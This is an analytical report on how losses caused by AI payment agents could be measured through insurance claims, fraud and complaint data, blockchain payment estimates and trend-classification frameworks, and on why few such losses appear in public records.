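Which policy covers a loss can also depend on whether a person approved the agent's work. Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors* describes a product from the reinsurer Munich Re, now on sale in South Africa, for AI that makes critical decisions on its own. If a person still reviews the output, a mistake falls under professional indemnity (known elsewhere as professional liability). A firm that stopped reviewing the output would therefore move its losses from professional indemnity to AI cover.

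### Fewer claims on file, more of them labelled

Exclusions remove claims from the data, while dedicated AI policies add claims labelled as AI. Suppose agents cause 100 insured losses a year, all filed without an AI label. Exclusions then remove cover for 60 of them, and new AI policies cover 20 of those 60. Insurers now pay 60 claims instead of 100, and the number of labelled claims rises from zero to 20, even though agents cause as many losses as before.

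An exclusion gives the insurer a reason to ask whether AI was involved, but it also gives the customer a reason not to mention it. If the insurer finds out and rejects the claim, the case may remain in its files but will not be counted in any total of money paid. ISO's definition of generative AI would not help much to sort such cases, because it covers any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". That includes both an agent that pays a false invoice and a chatbot that defames someone.

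Firms that buy AI insurance are unlikely to be typical of all firms with agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced a policy for its voice agents tied to a certification standard for agents, and Armilla includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system with each policy. Firms that pass such checks may have safer agents than average. But firms that expect trouble have more reason to buy insurance, which insurers call adverse selection. The loss rate on these policies could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for all firms with agents, and it may change as different kinds of firms start to buy them.

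### What insurers have published so far

No insurer or industry body appears to have published a count of claims involving AI agents for 2025 or 2026. Allianz Commercial's November 2026 report on AI claims comes closest. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip* (2026) says the insurer is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and that such cases could cost the whole industry around $100 million. The examples are accidents involving allegedly defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Neither involves an agent losing money for its user.

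On current claims data, AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz nevertheless thinks the confirmed cases are only a small part of the total. Its *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" of claims in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. That is plausible, particularly for fraud, but the number of unproven cases is unknown, so they cannot be used to estimate the hidden losses. Allianz also sells insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about risks that have yet to appear in claims.

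As evidence of growth, Allianz cites MIT's count of AI incidents, which rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Those incidents come from the AI Incident Database, not from insurers' files.

Allianz's four categories for AI losses could eventually produce better figures. A "direct AI loss" is caused mainly by the AI system, and an "AI-accelerated loss" occurs when AI helps someone commit fraud or another attack. The other two categories cover disputes in which AI is a material factor and losses that grow because a firm depends on AI. The bookkeeping firm's loss could count as direct because the agent paid the wrong party, or as AI-accelerated if the criminal had used AI to forge the invoice. Insurers would need a rule for such cases before they could compare totals.

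Once a category of claim is well established, an insurer can study it on a large scale. Allianz Commercial, for example, has analysed almost 8,000 business interruption claims over five years, worth almost €7 billion.

### Deductibles and slow claims

Even perfectly labeled claims data would leave out most small losses. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a group of firms has 80 losses of $5,000, 15 of $20,000 and five of $200,000, totaling $1.7 million. With a deductible of $10,000 per loss, only 20 losses lead to a payment, and insurers pay $1.1 million. If the deductible rises to $25,000, the number of paid claims falls by 75%, to five, and insurers pay $875,000, even though the agents did nothing differently.

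The claims would include almost no losses by shoppers, since these policies are for businesses. American Express's promised cover for agent errors is closer to insurance for a shopper's loss, such as an $84 pair of shoes.

Large claims can take years to resolve. The customer may discover the loss late, the client may sue, and the parties may argue about who was at fault. Totals for recent years will therefore keep rising, as Chainalysis's estimates do. The fairest comparison uses each year's total at the same age, such as 12 months after the year ends, but even that can mislead if insurers start to settle claims faster.

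Many liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. A payment error in 2025 could then appear as a 2027 claim, so a useful record would give both dates.

### A shared database of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their claims with public reports of AI failures. Neither source is enough by itself. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, which the insurer that paid would know about but the public might not. Some failures also go unnoticed because the agent seems to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. A company whose agent overpays a supplier by 2% every month won't file a claim if it doesn't notice the error.

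Their preliminary list of fields for the database includes:

- a summary of the incident
- the type of AI system and the model it used
- whether it was in live use, and whether inside the firm or with customers
- the kind of harm and the estimated loss
- the organisations involved
- the root causes and any technical evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions
- dates, place, sources and an incident number

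One of the harm categories is "pure economic", which would separate lost money from injuries and damaged property. To count agent-caused losses, insurers would need the same extra fields as the OECD's framework, plus the deductible and any cap. The incident number could link payments by several insurers for the same loss. The database would still need figures for policies and AI use, because insurers cannot calculate a loss rate from claims alone.

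A good precedent comes from the United States, where malpractice insurers worked with anaesthetists to study confidential claims and develop safer practices. Deaths among patients fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues cite researchers who consider the programme a major reason.

Competition is the main obstacle to sharing claims data. An insurer that knows more than its rivals about a new risk can set better prices, so it has a reason to keep its claims private. US antitrust law generally allows insurers to pool claims data, but they do not always do so. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give up less by sharing AI claims, because AI changes so quickly that old claims soon lose their value. This is reasonable, but it also means that a shared database would need constant updating to be useful for setting prices. Old claims would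 still be useful for studying trends.

Cyber insurers kept their data largely separate for years. In 2021, several large ones formed CyberAcuView, which pools its members' data and shares the analysis with them. A similar body for AI could help insurers set prices without giving outsiders any figures.

Regulators could make more of the data public. Trout and colleagues recommend requiring insurers to report the number of policies that explicitly cover AI, the premiums, and the loss ratio, which is roughly claims costs divided by premiums. US regulators already collect such figures for cyber insurance. The loss ratio on its own would be a poor measure of AI agents' mistakes, because it would double if insurers halved their prices and paid the same claims. Regulators would also need to ask for the number and cost of claims over payments that AI agents made.

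## Judging whether agent-caused losses are growing

An insurer can at least divide its claims by its number of policies. Most other counts of agent-caused losses come without any figure for how much people used agents. When such a count rises, agents may have handled more money, they may have lost more of each dollar, or somebody may have recorded a larger share of the losses. The three effects multiply:

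recorded loss = exposure × loss per unit of exposure × recording rate

In the invented example below, exposure is the money that agents spend.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $1 billion | $3 billion | × 3 |
| Loss per dollar spent | 1% | 0.8% | × 0.8 |
| True loss | $10 million | $24 million | × 2.4 |
| Recording rate | 5% | 15% | × 3 |
| Recorded loss | $0.5 million | $3.6 million | × 7.2 |

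The true loss rose 2.4-fold, while the share of spending that agents lost fell by a fifth. A newspaper with only the last row would report that agent losses had risen more than sevenfold.

Besides the exposure, a researcher needs to know how the recording rate changed. A researcher who only divided recorded losses by spending would get 0.05% in year 1 and 0.12% in year 2, and would conclude that agents had become more than twice as risky when they had improved. The level of the recording rate matters less for a trend. If the rate had stayed at 5%, recorded losses would have grown by a factor of 2.4, just as true losses did.

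In this example, total losses rose while the loss rate fell, so whether losses are growing depends on the measure. An issuer that budgets for refunds needs to know the total, while a customer deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know the rate.

### A framework for comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues, who described the six filters between a harm and a database entry, also propose a way to compare two periods when the data are poor. It starts with a question in four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in both periods from the best evidence available:

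- tier 1: a direct measurement from an authoritative source
- tier 2: an estimate that combines several partial sources
- tier 3: a plausible range from experts
- tier 4: no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate behind it. If both trends are clear enough, the case falls into one of four classes:

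| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Otherwise it is "unclassifiable", which the team treats as a proper finding because it shows where data are missing.

Their main example concerns US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it in a conversation. Nobody publishes a count of these events, so the team combined estimates of weekly users with OpenAI's figures for the share of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning and for how often its models respond badly. Exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, a factor of 3, while harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7.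 The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, and the team classed the case as mitigating, even though harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

To allow for errors, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws random values for all four estimates many times and classifies each draw. It then moves weight to "unclassifiable" if the direction of a trend varies across draws. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the chatbot case came out as 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

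Applying the same calculation and factors to the true losses in the invented example above gives about 70% unclassifiable, 20% mitigating and 10% escalating. A one-fifth fall in the loss rate is too small to detect with estimates that rough, and the real figures for agents are much rougher.

Harm is much easier to measure when records are better. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, so the team could measure the harm directly from official data. Reported incidents almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled. The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

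Fraud is harder to judge because criminals do not report their attempts. For deepfake investment scams, the team used FBI complaints about all investment fraud, which rose about 1.5 times from 2024 to 2025, while losses rose about 1.3 times. They could not estimate how many people the scammers had approached, so they labelled the question unclassifiable. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by counting everyone at risk as exposed, rather than just the people criminals targeted, which they call "a rather weak denominator".

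Losses from tricked agents have the same problem, because nobody knows how many planted instructions agents read and ignore. An agent's own mistakes are easier to study because every payment is an opportunity to make one, and a card network or wallet provider could count the payments.

### The question for agent payments

In this format, one could ask how much people and organisations that let AI agents spend their money lose through the agents' actions in each calendar year, per $1,000 the agents pay out. The risk event would be an agent-caused loss under the case definition, net of refunds received within 180 days. A comparison of 2025 with 2026 would therefore have to wait for the last refunds until the end of June 2027.

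The trend is better judged separately for registered card agents, agents that use a customer's login, blockchain wallets and business payments, because users who move between these routes can change the overall loss rate even if no route becomes safer. The comparison should also use the same months in both years. The Paypers reports that Mastercard expected holiday shopping to speed up the adoption of agents, so comparing September with December would mix growth with seasonal effects.

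### Exposure on cards and in online shops

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive expects agent payments to remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business through the coming year. In July, Mastercard cited research that put "agent-mediated" purchases at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. But "mediated" could include purchases in which an agent only found the product and a person paid.

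Retail figures often measure something broader still. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US shopping sites rose 91% in a year. Adobe counts consumers who click a link in an AI tool, most of whom presumably do their own buying. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI suggestions would influence $75.8 billion of sales in the week to Cyber Monday. The same Salesforce report found that only 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases, so using the $75.8 billion as exposure would greatly understate the loss rate.

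*Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, comes closer to the right measure. It counts orders that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Forter gives no absolute number, so this could be a rise from 100 orders to 19,700 or from 10,000 to almost 2 million. Some of the growth may also come from Forter getting better at recognising agents.

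The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. In the research Mastercard cited, agent-mediated purchases made up 0.4% of online transactions but only 0.2% of their value, so the average one was half the size of the average online purchase. The two sources probably cover different kinds of purchase, so a researcher could not safely multiply the number of purchases from one by the average value from the other.

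Web traffic can rise much faster than spending. Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* describes data from HUMAN Security, which protects websites from bots. Agents sent about eight times as many requests in October 2026 as in August, and Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, sent 59% of October's total. In October, only 1.9% of requests reached checkout or payment pages, down from 2.4% in September. But total requests grew 2.6-fold between those two months, so the number that reached these pages roughly doubled, though reaching a checkout page is not the same as placing an order.

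### Exposure on blockchains

The most detailed public data on agents' spending concern x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. The seller's server replies to a request with a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature and puts the transfer on a blockchain. Both agents and simple scripts can use x402 to buy a single piece of data for a few cents.

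Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in payments through known facilitators since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests to estimate how much of it came from agents:

- The permissive test accepts payers whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size.
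- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have registered as an agent or paid more than one seller.

By these tests, agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million. Hodge notes that an agent repeatedly buying the same service would look like a script, so even the higher figure may be too low.

Other analysts use different criteria for which payments to include. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from the analytics firm Artemis, which excluded test payments and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. These exclusions matter because Artemis flagged an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed from November 2025 to February 2026, and 90% on one day, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, looked at all payments of a similar technical form,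 including deposits at exchanges and transfers between blockchains.

| Estimate | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, all payments of this form | August 2026 alone | $2.59 billion |
| Hodge, all payments through known facilitators | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after removing suspicious patterns | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million |
| Visa and Artemis, without wash and test payments | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million |
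| Hodge, permissive test for agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | About $1.9 million |
| Hodge, strict test for agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | About $150,000 |

Dividing losses by Bitquery's total would misstate agents' loss rate, because the total consists mostly of other people's exchange deposits and similar transfers. About 90% of the money moved on one blockchain, Arbitrum, which handled less than 2% of the payments.

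Even the direction of the trend depends on whether it is measured in dollars or in payments. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value of x402 payments fell 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. The number of payments had meanwhile rebounded to 2.89 million a month, though this was still about 40% below its peak. Dollars are the better measure of exposure if agents mostly lose money by paying the wrong amount, but the number of payments also matters if each one carries a similar small risk of going to the wrong party.

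### How many victims complain

The recording rate is even harder to estimate than exposure, but research on consumer fraud gives a rough idea. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. The surveys asked people directly about their experiences, so they included victims who had never complained.

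| Where victims complained | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Card company, bank or other payment firm | About 12% |
| Government body or Better Business Bureau (a private complaints service) | 4.8% |
| Government body | Less than 3% |

These rates are for fraud victims. A customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes has even less reason to complain to the government, and more reason to contact the shop. Complaint rates also depend heavily on the type of problem. Of the victims billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, and an agent's unwanted purchase might feel similar to the customer.

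A complaint adds to a count of agent losses only if it mentions the agent and somebody records that. If 12% of customers complain to their bank, half of them mention the agent, and the bank's staff note it half the time, the recording rate would be 3%. Both of the one-half figures are guesses, and staff at most banks may almost never note the agent because the forms have no place for it. For government data, a rate above 1% or 2% would be surprising.

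Anderson found little or no change in complaint rates across the three surveys. A steady rate, even a low one, does not distort measured growth. But agents are new, and the share of their errors that gets recorded could change quickly. If an issuer promised to refund agents' errors and the share of customers who complained rose from 12% to 36%, recorded losses would triple even if agents made no more mistakes than before.

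The share of lost money that is reported can differ from the share of victims who report, since people may be more likely to report large losses. *AARP Research Examines Consumer Awareness, Experiences with Fraud* (Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative, 2025) puts the FTC's total for reported fraud losses at $12.5 billion in 2024, up 25%, which implies about $10 billion in 2023. The FTC estimated that actual losses in 2023 could have been as high as $158.3 billion, in which case people reported about 6% of the money they lost.

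Surveys also miss losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed 890 people again a year after their answers had identified them as fraud victims, and 81% did not report having been victims. Some may have forgotten or felt embarrassed, and the first survey may have wrongly counted others as victims. A survey about agents should therefore ask about the past month or two and, if possible, check the answers against card statements.

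### An attempt at an answer for 2026

For 2025 and 2026, the harm part of the question reaches only tier 4. The known blockchain cases from 2026 set a floor of about $40,000 for that year's losses. A high guess is $20 million for every $1 trillion of online sales, if agents make 0.2% of those sales, the share Mastercard cited, and lose 1% of what they spend. That is 500 times the floor, even without bank transfers and business payments. The range is well over a factor of 100, so the loss rate is unclassifiable under the rules of Mengesha and colleagues.

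Total losses from shopping agents very likely rose in 2026, at least on Forter's network, though nobody can say whether the loss per dollar rose or fell. If agents placed 197 times as many orders at similar prices, the loss per dollar would have had to fall by more than 99% to keep total losses from rising. Even if nine-tenths of that growth came from better detection of agents, it would have had to fall by about 95%. Agents may have improved in a year, but probably not that much. This argument does not work for x402, where the value of payments dropped for several months.

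### How large losses must be to show in a national total

Instead of looking for individual cases, a researcher could watch a national fraud total for an unexplained rise. Fraud losses on British cards, for example, were £594.9 million in 2025. The researcher would need to know how much this total normally changes from year to year, ideally from a decade or more of figures. British losses from all payment fraud rose 4% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 unauthorised losses fell 2% and remote purchase losses fell 10%. These changes are a rough guide, and the table assumes normal changes of 5% and 10%.

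Most agent mistakes never enter the fraud total, so the true losses are larger than the rise they produce in it. That rise is noticeable only if it exceeds the total's normal change. The smallest agent loss that would be noticeable is therefore the fraud total multiplied by its normal percentage change, then divided by the share of agent losses that banks record as fraud.

| Share of agent losses that banks record as fraud | Visible above a 5% change | Visible above a 10% change |
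|---|---|---|
| 100% | £30 million | £59 million |
| 25% | £119 million | £238 million |
| 10% | £297 million | £595 million |
| 5% | £595 million | £1.19 billion |

If banks record a tenth of agent losses as fraud, British card customers' agents could lose almost £300 million a year before recorded fraud rose above its normal range. At a loss rate of 1%, the agents would have to spend about £30 billion a year to lose that much. Even then, researchers could not tell from the total what had caused the rise, and a campaign that reduced other fraud by the same amount would hide it.

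Dispute counts have a similar weakness. Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, an average increase of about 5% a year (Visa, 2026). One million disputes over agents' purchases would be less than 1% of the 2025 total.

An issuer could detect much smaller losses by comparing groups of customers. Suppose it compares 100,000 customers who have registered an agent with 100,000 similar customers who have not, and the second group files 1,000 disputes in a year. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 90 disputes, so if the first group filed 1,200, the issuer would have good evidence of a difference. It would then need to rule out explanations other than the agents. People who use agents may buy more online, so the issuer should compare disputes per purchase and check whether the groups already differed before the first group registered agents.

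### The effect of one large loss

A single entry can make up most of a year's total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot conversations and found that the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that each described a widespread pattern rather than one person's case.

Money behaves in the same way, as another invented example shows:

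| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of $100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Losses of $5 million | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $5.12 million | $140,000 |
| Number of losses | 1,000 | 1,201 | 1,400 |
| Median loss | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The total amount lost rises 51-fold and then falls by 97%, while the number of losses grows by 17% to 20% a year. Someone who saw only the totals might credit a new safety rule for the fall in year 3.

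The median, the loss in the middle when all are sorted by size, shows that a typical loss did not change. But it does not reflect the $5 million loss, and it can change just because more losses are recorded. If an agent's provider added a complaints button in year 3 and 1,500 more customers reported losses of $10 each, the median would drop from $100 to $10. A good annual table would therefore give the total, the number of losses and the median, and list the largest losses separately.

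### Two readings of the silence

Hardly any agent-caused losses appear in public records. This could mean that the losses are small, or that nobody records them.

The small amount of money that agents handle supports the first reading. By Hodge's strict test, agents spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, so they could not lose more than about $132,000 a year there. But both of his tests exclude payers whose payments average a dollar or more, so an agent that an attacker tricked into one payment of $5,000 would probably drop out of the estimate. In ordinary shopping, approval steps and blocks on agents keep losses down. When Reuters tested Muse in November, the agent asked for approval before each purchase, and several retailers' bot defences stopped it from buying.

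Other evidence suggests that agents' mistakes are not rare. In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark in which 22 AI models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that was unsuitable or that the model had not asked enough questions to justify. The share of real money lost must be far lower, since some of those purchases would have suited the customer by luck and customers could return many of the others. The test also did not cover checkout and payment. But if even a small fraction of such errors happen in real shops, the lack of public cases is due more to losses going unrecorded than to agents avoiding mistakes.

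Direct evidence also shows that agents go unrecorded. In data that the security company Arkose Labs collected on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September, legitimate agents gave no verified identity in 97.7% of their sessions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). These sessions include logins and registrations as well as purchases, so the share for payments could differ. On Forter's network, only 20% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through a commerce protocol, a standard way for agents to place orders.

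A lack of reported losses suggests that losses are small only where a large loss would probably have become public. If each loss has a chance *p* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that *n* losses all stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small values of *p*, this drops below 5% once *n* exceeds about 3 divided by *p*. The chances in the table are invented, but their order follows from who would notice each loss and who would have to report it.

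| Channel and size of each loss | Invented chance that one becomes public | Number that could stay hidden | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's agent buys the wrong item, $60 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | $9 million |
| Agent makes a wrong transfer through a customer's bank login, $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15 million |
| Agent pays the wrong address from a firm's private stablecoin wallet, $50,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 | $30 million |
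| Firm's agent pays a false invoice, $300,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | $90 million |
| Agent fails at a listed company, $50 million | 9 in 10 | 1 | $50 million |

These limits assume that no cases have become public, but a few have, such as the $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator. With one known case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so there could be 235,000 wrong purchases of $60 instead of 150,000. The total number of purchases agents make sets a second limit. If 1% went wrong, agents would have to make 15 million purchases to produce 150,000 wrong ones, and the card networks could easily say whether there were that many.

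It also matters whether the mistakes are assumed to be independent. If a faulty update made one popular agent buy 10,000 people the wrong item in a day, customers would discuss it online and a journalist would probably hear of it. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden failure of a widely used agent than against the same number of scattered mistakes.

The first reading is most convincing for x402, because so little money moves through it, and for losses large enough that a listed company would have to disclose them. The second reading is more likely for shoppers' small purchases, where mistakes happen and nobody counts them, though they may not yet add up to much. Hidden losses could be largest in business payments, because a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without being material to investors. Exposure may also grow next in business payments.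 According to Hobart-Williams, Visa expects them, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses of agents to gain commercial traction.
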